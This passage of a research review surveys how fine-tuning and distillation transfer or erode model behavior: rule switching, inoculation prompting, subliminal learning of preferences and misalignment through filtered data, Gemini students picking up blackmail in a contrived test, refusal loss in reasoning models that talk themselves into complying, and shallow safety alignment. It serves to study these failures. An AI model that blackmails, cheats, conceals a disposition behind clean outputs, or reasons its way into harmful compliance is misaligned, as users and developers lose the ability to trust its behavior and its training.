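| Language tag says Spanish | Tag says English | Still follows the tag |
| Tag says English, French or German | Tag says Spanish | Still follows the tag |
| Tag says English, British English or Scottish English | Tag says Spanish | Answers in some kind of English |
| Solve a math problem correctly | Make a deliberate arithmetic mistake | Solves it correctly |
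| Write like a 7-year-old if the year is 2025, otherwise formally; the year is 2025 | The same, but the year is 2026 | Writes like a 7-year-old |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Still follows the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |

The year prompt is an example of a flag setting, where the prompt states what to do for each value of a flag and the flag has the same value throughout training. In almost all of these settings, the model came to ignore the flag. Some of the settings had a matched version without a flag. In one flag setting, the prompt told the model to refuse to write a haiku if x was below 0.9 and to write it otherwise, and x was always below 0.9 in training. In the matched version, the training prompts told the model to refuse, and the test prompts told it to write the haiku. Without the flag, models carried the trained behavior over to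 the test prompts much less often. In a flag setting, the test prompts differ from the training prompts by only a few characters, which may be why the trained behavior carries over so easily.

Variety in the training prompts usually preserved the original rule. A model that has to answer in English, French or German can't ignore the tag, and it then follows the tag for Spanish too. This resembles adding an example with f = 0 to the two-weight problem. Three varieties of English weren't enough, presumably because the model could fit nearly all of that data by always writing English. Adding unrelated data didn't stop models from switching, even when ordinary instruction-following examples made up 90% of the training data, and most models then switched after fewer examples of the original kind.

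### Off-policy training, self-distillation and reinforcement learning

The English-tag experiment used off-policy training on another model's answers. Xu and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own saved answers, and reinforcement learning with two different rewards. All of these methods caused some switches, but fewer than off-policy training did at the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The researchers did not choose the settings at random, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact switch rates.

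Self-distillation also caused the model to switch rules, particularly in settings with thresholds such as x < 0.9. This is the most surprising case, because the training answers already match the model's behavior and don't favor a new rule. Reinforcement learning may have had less effect because the version used here, GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, the rewards produce no update.

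Xu and colleagues suggest that regularization could explain some of the switches, and they give a linear regression example similar to the two-weight one. If the flag never changes, the model doesn't need to read it, and pressure toward small weights might erode its ability to do so. But this doesn't explain why the model would lose that ability before the many others it doesn't use.

The explanation has two further problems. First, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen, so a penalty on the added weights would pull the model back toward its original behavior, not away from it. Second, the explanation doesn't fit the effect of the learning rate. In the two-weight example, a learning rate N times lower needs about N times as many steps to have the same effect. In a companion post, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat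 their model organisms*, lower rates were often far less effective than this would predict. In some settings, even 50 times the expected number of steps didn't remove the original behavior.

Another possible explanation is that ignoring an instruction might help the model predict the training answers. If a model occasionally writes in capitals when instructed not to, it could reduce its loss by giving less weight to formatting instructions. This can't explain self-distillation, where there is no such loss to reduce. Xu and colleagues doubt that any short theory will explain all their results.

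### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to the prompts could reverse a result. Training on English made the model ignore a Spanish tag, but training on Spanish did not make it ignore an English one. Xu and colleagues note that Qwen has seen much more English than Spanish, though they find this explanation unsatisfying. It is even harder to explain why plants would displace animals when elephants don't displace cats. The choice of teacher also mattered, and smaller models switched less often than larger ones, which the researchers hadn't expected.

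Wording also affected inoculation prompting, a technique that developers might use for safety. The developer trains a model on examples of cheating but tells it in each prompt to cheat, so that it is less likely to cheat when nobody asks. Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 1,073 examples, which substantially reduced cheating in later tests. When they phrased the instruction as a flag, with 0 for cheating and 1 for doing what the user intended, the model cheated at least as much as it did without inoculation. Rewording the test prompt made the technique work again.

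A model can come to depend on a feature that was the same in every training prompt. According to *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase can teach a model to show a behavior only when that feature is present, even though the developer wanted the behavior everywhere. A model might instead learn to ignore a feature that never varied, and it's hard to tell in advance which will happen.

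### Could general damage explain the switches?

A reader of the post by Xu and colleagues suggested that training might just have made the models worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines had found that even training a model on its own saved answers can do this. If so, a model that ignores a Spanish tag might also ignore many other instructions, and the experiment would be little evidence of how models choose between two rules. MMLU is a weak check for this problem because the model only has to choose from the listed answers.

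Xu and colleagues responded by re-analyzing their results, now counting a switch only if the model also kept more than 90% of its original performance on difficult math problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction following. Self-distillation looked stronger than before because it did less damage to other abilities. The other main conclusions stayed the same.

When training reduced a model's abilities, further training on as few as ten examples from the relevant benchmark often restored performance without bringing back much of the original behavior on the test prompts. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* likewise found that a small amount of training to restore a model's original reasoning style recovered most of its lost performance. The switch in behavior therefore seems at least partly separate from the loss of abilities.

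Some of the switches may still depend on a mild general decline in the model's abilities. A model could lose almost a tenth of its instruction-following performance and still pass the stricter test. Xu and colleagues also found that mixing in the original model's answers to unrelated prompts preserved the model's abilities better but made switches less common.

But general damage can't easily explain why a model ignores a Spanish tag after training on English alone and follows it after training on English, French and German. The content of the training prompts clearly matters. A derived model could lose one of its teacher's rules this way while its benchmark scores barely change, so the developer would have to test it on prompts where the rule makes a difference to find out.

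## What passes to the student without being shown

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that never appear in its training data. After training only on lists of numbers its teacher generated, a model may name the same favorite animal as the teacher, or give harmful advice as the teacher does. The student's behavior in a state the teacher never visited can therefore depend on which teacher generated the data, even if the data contain nothing relevant to that state.

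### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. In the main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict number format, so no words could get through. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining answers. This student preferred owls much more often than the original model did. They also compared it with a control student trained on numbers that the model wrote without the owl instruction.

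The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or math solutions instead of numbers. Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, also passed to students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step math solutions, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. Its student became misaligned too, while students of aligned teachers did not.

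Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by reading the data, and language models they prompted to look for it didn't reliably find it either. The numbers usually didn't affect a student built on a different base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. These results suggested that the signal depends on shared initialization.

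### Why a small step can't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and the student both start from the weights $\theta_0$. The teacher acquires its trait by taking one small gradient step on some loss L, which is lower the stronger the trait is:

$$\Delta_T=-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes a small step toward the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which may have nothing to do with the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on those inputs with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, its step is

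$$\Delta_S=\alpha\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where α is the student's learning rate. Multiplying the two steps together gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's step is therefore never negative. Since the teacher's step follows the negative gradient of L, the student's step can't raise L either, to first order. With KL divergence in place of squared error, a positive semidefinite matrix appears between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, and the inner product still can't be negative.

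The two-weight student from the previous section shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. It computes x + bf + c, and f is 1 in every training example. Suppose the trait is a high value of b, and the teacher has raised b by 0.1. The teacher's outputs on the training data rise by 0.1. The student matches them by raising b and c by 0.05 each, so it picks up half of the trait even though f never varied in the data.

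But the theorem also allows the student's step to be zero. If the teacher had raised b by 0.1 and lowered c by 0.1, its outputs on the training data would not have changed, and the student would have learned nothing. Before the experiments, one could reasonably have expected that a student trained on the teacher's numbers would likewise learn nothing of its preference for owls. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so it can't explain why the effect is large enough to notice.

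The guarantee also covers only the weights and the loss L, so the student can move toward the teacher's weights while its output in some states moves away from the teacher's. For example, when the teacher raises b alone, its output at f = −0.5 falls by 0.05, while the student's rises by 0.025.

The theorem assumes a single small step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the language model experiments used many steps on filtered samples of text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the many-step case on a small handwritten-digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any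 digit images, the student then classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%.

The student's training gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. So a weak bias that persists over many steps can transfer a whole ability, though removing the bias required knowing what the ability was.

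### Steering vectors

Language models seem to transfer preferences in a similar way, but through their activations, the internal values they compute while processing text. A steering vector is a fixed vector that changes a model's behavior when added to these activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. The vector makes the model more likely to mention cats, but it also shifts the model's number predictions in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to predict the shifted numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats.

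Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. The teacher still had the instruction to love cats, but students trained on its numbers no longer picked up the preference. Students did pick it up from numbers written by a model with the vector and no instruction. In a trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait.

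This explains why some traits transfer and others don't. Of the 16 animals in the experiment, students generally learned to like the ones whose vectors strongly changed the original model's preferences. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't learn to like those animals, so the theorem's zero-effect case does occur for some traits. Students even learned random vectors, which matched no recognizable trait. The explanation is incomplete, though, because adding the learned vector to the original Qwen model did not reproduce the student's full preference for cats.

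### How much the starting weights matter

Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student that was trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about preferences when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

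Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without LoRA, and without shared starting weights. They worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models, and trained many students on numbers from animal-loving teachers. They then counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
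|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared initialization is therefore not necessary, but it makes transfer through numbers much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation might transfer less.

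Some of the hidden signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn to match how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This destroyed any pattern within a sequence, yet the new data kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had largely eliminated transfer, probably because order matters more in those models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher acts much like a random network when it writes numbers, so only a student with matching internal structures can recover the preference. That fits the strong transfer between identical models, but not the weaker transfer between different ones.

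### Sampled text, full probabilities and on-policy distillation

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that on-policy distillation doesn't avoid the problem, even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, to make a misaligned teacher. The students started as the original Llama model and trained either on general questions or on math problems. When the teacher wrote the answers to the general questions, a filter removed the misaligned ones.

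The original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test questions, and the teachers to 83.3% on average. The students' rates were in between:

| What the student trained on | 1,200 general questions | 7,500 math problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's text, with its probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Its own text, with the teacher's probability for each token (on-policy distillation) | 67.2% | 24.5% |

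On-policy distillation might have just reinforced the student's own occasional bad answers. To check, Askin and colleagues used another model to remove misaligned answers before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the student's answers. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

Distillation on probabilities also allows the training text to come from a model other than the teacher. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, one teacher was misaligned in medical tutoring and another in summarizing sports texts. A student of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time after training on that teacher's own text, and 51.7% after training on the sports teacher's text. A student of the sports teacher gave them only 12.8% of the time after training on the medical teacher's text. The type of misalignment also matched the teacher that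 supplied the probabilities. Good behavior transferred the same way, and an aligned teacher could realign a misaligned student even on harmful text.

How much transfers still depends on the prompts, and the rates are much lower for math. Answers to general questions about health or money can contain slightly bad advice that a filter would miss, so part of the difference between the two columns may come from ordinary content rather than a hidden signal.

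The transfer of preferences in on-policy distillation also has an ordinary explanation. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in places where the student wrote something else, and a loss over many possible tokens includes that probability. Tang and colleagues trained students on their own text with a loss over the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Excluding 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer of a preference for bears. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none did when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

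This can't explain the on-policy result for Llama, whose loss used only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. In that case, the teacher may have gradually shifted the student's ordinary word choices. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), however, a teacher instructed to speak only Spanish passed on the habit in most setups, but not in on-policy distillation with reverse KL. A student that answers in English writes hardly any Spanish for such a teacher to reward.

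If a developer doesn't know which trait to look for, the student's weights may help. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how its weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes a task requires vary between datasets. Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets, which makes the consistent part stand out. A developer can then amplify that part to see what it does, or remove it. The method found and suppressed animal preferences. Misalignment could be harder, because the method assumes consistent transfer and the Llama students' misalignment varied more than twofold with the prompts.

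### Gemini's blackmail and date confusion

Google DeepMind ran into a practical version of this problem in 2026. Developers often try to remove a bad trait by filtering examples of it out of the fine-tuning data, but this works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressing doubt that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test that gave it the opportunity.

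To find the source of these traits, the researchers took the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, before any fine-tuning, and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. They used the same prompts each time but took the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the original Olmo data, which other models had written. The student blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on Gemini's answers, and did both much less when trained on the Olmo answers. With answers from Kimi or GLM, its behavior also roughly followed the teacher's own tendencies. Distress dropped with the Olmo prompts, whichever teacher wrote the answers.

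The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date, and in 540 an answer involved role-play. They tried two changes to the training set with Gemini's answers:

- **Dropping the prompts:** removing the date prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, and removing the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail.
- **Swapping the answers:** keeping the same prompts but using the Olmo answers for them removed the trait.

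Conversely, using Gemini's answers for only those prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to produce the trait. Blackmail was especially easy to transfer. It increased when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 safety-dataset prompts that at least one of the models had refused.

Filtering may fail because mild versions of a trait survive it. For example, a model that readily plays a part may go along with a blackmail scenario, and some of this readiness could remain in answers that the filter doesn't count as role-play. Another possible explanation is that the student infers a character from its training data. If the remaining answers still resemble Gemini's, the student may fill in the rest of Gemini's personality, including parts it saw described in pretraining. The researchers doubt the simplest version of this explanation, in which the student learns to be "Gemini", because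 the three traits behaved differently.

Underspecification is a third possibility. If no training example shows how to respond to a document dated 2026, the student falls back on what it learned elsewhere, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues on behavior-compatible training. Replacing an example's answer with a different one prevents this in a way that deleting the example does not. Falling back on pretraining alone can't explain the date confusion or the blackmail, because both varied with the teacher even when the prompts and pretrained model were the same. It could explain the distress, which varied little with the teacher.

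Google DeepMind considers classic subliminal learning unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initializations. Tang and colleagues did find transfer through numbers between different models, but it was usually small, so their results weaken that argument without overturning it. The students also doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' rates.

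An open replication found the same difference between deleting examples and replacing their answers. It trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model, on Gemma 4 31B's answers to 20,000 Olmo prompts. Gemma blackmails almost every time in one version of the test, and training on its answers raised the student's rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails cut it to 8.7%.

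The transfer failed in two other students. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers, even though it engaged with the scenario. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model blackmailed in about 3% of runs or less, probably because it was too small to follow the scenario at all.

The same Llama model did pick up political censorship. It trained on a Qwen model's answers to the 20,000 prompts, of which a filter flagged only four as sensitive about China. Trained without those four, the student still denied about 35% of documented facts on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model lowered this to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. A developer who knows which states matter can therefore do more by adding good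 answers there than by deleting bad ones.

### Imprinting an attitude to harm

Gemini's answers covered many topics, so it's hard to know what the students learned from them. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used narrower data. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people when this helped it reach a goal and the other to avoid it. These two versions and the original model then served as teachers, answering science and other reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three answered correctly, so the training sets contained the same questions and no harmful requests or refusals.

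They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. The table gives the share of cases in which two of the students avoided harm:

| Student and training method | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
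| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Granite comes from a different developer than Qwen, so shared weights can't explain its results. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it nearly vanished in Granite. The teacher's attitude had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests, so a loss of refusals may need a different explanation.

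Part of the signal was in a few tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions reduced the gaps little, if at all. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not eliminate the gap for any student. A developer who checked only that the answers were correct and harmless would have accepted both training sets.

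### Abilities that stayed behind

Distillation can also leave behind abilities that the teacher has but doesn't show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied unlearning, which is training that makes a model stop showing an unwanted ability. Usually the ability is only hidden, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, trained it to suppress its Korean, and distilled it into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. The student kept the English, but when fine-tuned on Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the teacher did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar for multiplication and division, though weaker for one unlearning method that had suppressed the ability less cleanly.

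Two models can behave almost identically on all the data and still differ in what a little further training brings out. Lee and colleagues trained two students to copy a teacher that had never learned Korean. One student started from random weights, and the other was a model that already knew English and Korean. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text, but when they were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the other student did.

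Distilling into a student with random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. They shrank the copy's weights, added random noise, and then distilled the original teacher into it. More damage made the hidden ability harder to recover but required more training to restore the other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. On Gemma 2 2B, it made knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks harder to recover, but the model lost about five points on MMLU.

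Starting weights explain part of the contrast with subliminal learning. A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can learn even an ability from unrelated data, as the digit classifier did, and one that starts as a copy of the teacher already has whatever the teacher is hiding. But the Granite and Nemotron students acquired traits without sharing their teachers' weights.

Those students had already learned from their own pretraining what blackmail is and how to trade safety against a goal, so the data only had to change how likely they were to do either. A network with random weights has to learn Korean from the examples it sees, which takes far more information than changing such a tendency.

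The teachers differed too. The harm-accepting teacher showed its attitude whenever a situation called for it, and a trace of this remained in its ordinary answers. The unlearned teacher suppressed its Korean wherever the researchers tested it. Its student also trained on Korean text, so it learned the suppressed behavior directly. In that respect the experiment is more like swapping answers in the Gemini data than dropping prompts, and it doesn't show that leaving an ability out of the distillation data will make it disappear.

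None of these experiments paired a teacher that hides a bad disposition with a student that has its own pretraining. Such a teacher would behave well in every recorded answer. Proposals to remove a model's bad traits by distilling it depend on the student learning only the good behavior, but the student could also learn something of the teacher's hidden disposition.

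## Refusals and other safety behavior after distillation

Developers usually use distillation to teach a student model a skill, with data that contain few or no harmful requests. Every answer in these data helps the user, so the student can fit them equally well by always helping or by helping unless the request is harmful. Many students are chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and distillation can make them lose that behavior.

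### Distillation on harmless instructions

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, all with earlier safety training. They trained the students on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with a loss that weighted the dataset's reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities equally. They then measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the student goes along with, on four benchmarks.

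They also varied the format. A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which adds special markers where the user's turn and the answer begin. One version of each student trained with the template and another trained on the same text without it. The main tests always used the template. These are the results on the two benchmarks with the largest changes:

| Student and benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
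|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The Gemma student's harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 percentage points, although nothing in its training data was harmful. Fine-tuning the same model on the reference answers alone also raised harmful compliance, to 53.2%, so the increase wasn't specific to distillation. The teacher's probabilities gave no protection, and for Llama on HarmBench they made harmful compliance more common, at 39.8% compared with 22.5% for fine-tuning alone.

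Dropping the template during training is easy, but it seems to have moved some of the damage to prompts without the template, which the main tests left out. When tested on such prompts, the Gemma student trained without the template complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% for the original model. That student also learned less, with its score for matching reference answers rising by 1.3 points, compared with 7.8 for the student trained with the template.

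Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the template on the student's side. But giving the template to the Gemma student and not to its teacher raised compliance by only 2.3 points, which suggests that the cause is the combination of using it with both.

The change also appeared in the students' activations. A chat model's activations differ on average between harmful and harmless prompts, and researchers call the direction of this difference a refusal direction. This direction stayed almost the same as in the original model in students trained without the template (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97), but the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 in students trained with it.

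### Students of reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 training examples to turn six smaller Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models too. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rates the teacher's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the largest student with both its teacher and its starting model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each handled safely:

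| Type of request | Starting model (Llama 3.3 70B) | Student | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student's safety scores don't come only from its becoming more like R1, because then they would all lie between those of R1 and Llama 3.3. Its score for cyberattacks does, since it kept much of the caution that R1 lacks. But it was less safe than either model for policy breaches and code misuse. On requests involving hate or toxicity, it was 11 points safer than Llama 3.3.

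Results for all six students are more mixed. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each student with the chat model from the same family. Four of the six were worse at recognizing risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the 14-billion-parameter student had the largest drop, from 91.6% to 81.9%. But when they answered risky questions, four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than the chat models did. The smallest student's rate was 7.1%, compared with 15.8% for its chat model. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students had higher rates than their chat models, at about 1% compared with zero.

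Only the 70-billion-parameter student began as a chat model. DeepSeek built the other five on plain pretrained models, although the paper treats chat models as the starting points for all six. Those five had no trained refusals to lose. Where they were less safe than the corresponding chat model, they had failed to acquire safety behavior that the chat model got from its own training.

The clearest evidence that models lose refusals comes from those that researchers could test both before and after training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested a range of reasoning models on 313 harmful prompts. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the prompts before reasoning training and with 60% to 95% afterwards. One of the worst affected, s1.1-7B, had trained on only 1,000 science problems and puzzles.

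The trained models could still recognize harm. When Yong and Bach asked them whether the same prompts were safe, they classified the prompts as unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. In many of the failures, the model's reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful, followed by a justification for complying, such as the assumption that someone who wanted to steal credit card details was a security professional. The common phrases in this kind of reasoning didn't appear in s1.1's training data. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced a version that refused over 95% of harmful requests.

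So these models seem to have lost the tendency to refuse but kept the knowledge that refusing relied on. The quick repair of their refusals is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a pretrained model that had never refused anything might also learn to refuse from a few dozen examples. The loss also occurred without a teacher, in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

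Fine-tuning can also make models refuse questions they should answer. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found that models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning refused 82.7% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for the matching chat models. The same group of models produced more than twice as much toxic text under neutral instructions, so a developer who counted only refusals might have wrongly thought the models had become more careful.

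### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Refusals may erode so easily because they depend largely on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers gave the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue from, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

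They then compared the chat and pretrained versions token by token on harmful answers written by another model. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had made the model very unlikely to start such an answer, but had barely changed how it would continue one. When the chat models continued a harmful answer already under way, their rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

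For the chat model, a half-written harmful answer is an unvisited state, because people who write training examples don't naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse. On-policy reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which ought to help, but a model that has learned to refuse from the first token rarely starts a harmful answer, so it gets little training in stopping partway through one.

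This would also help explain the damage from harmless data. Harmless answers begin by complying with the request, so training on them could shift the few token choices that refusals depend on. Qi and colleagues saw the largest shifts at the first tokens when they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples. It is reasonable to guess that the same thing drives the erosion in Budathoki and colleagues' students, but this would need to be measured separately.

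Qi and colleagues propose creating the missing states, as Pomerleau did with shifted road images. They trained on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This made the trained model differ more from the untrained one at later points in harmful answers, and often made it harder to push into harmful behavior. They also found that penalizing large changes to the first tokens during later fine-tuning helped preserve refusals.

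Later work has found other ways to reach these states. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens far into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged over three models rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models continue to represent harm internally as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is weak in the answer's tokens but strong if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. As with Yong and Bach's reasoning models, the models contain this information but their behavior doesn't reflect it.

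Refusals can also be shallow in a reasoning model's chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, whether an 8-billion-parameter R1 student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student that copies reasoning may learn its form without all of its function. Comparing these two models is a weak test of that idea, because they differ in so many other ways.

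### Distilling a teacher's reasoning about safety rules

If training a student on skills doesn't also teach it to behave safely, a developer can add examples of safe behavior to the training data. In deliberative alignment, the teacher receives a request together with the written policy for that kind of request, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A filter removes unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the student on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the student learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

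In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested distillation with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers did more damage to the students' other abilities. The 14-billion-parameter student, for example, lost about half its score on general tasks after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

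The students remained inconsistent about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. They also compared each answer's token probabilities with those of the student's starting model. The probabilities were closer for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the student sometimes reverts to its earlier behavior.

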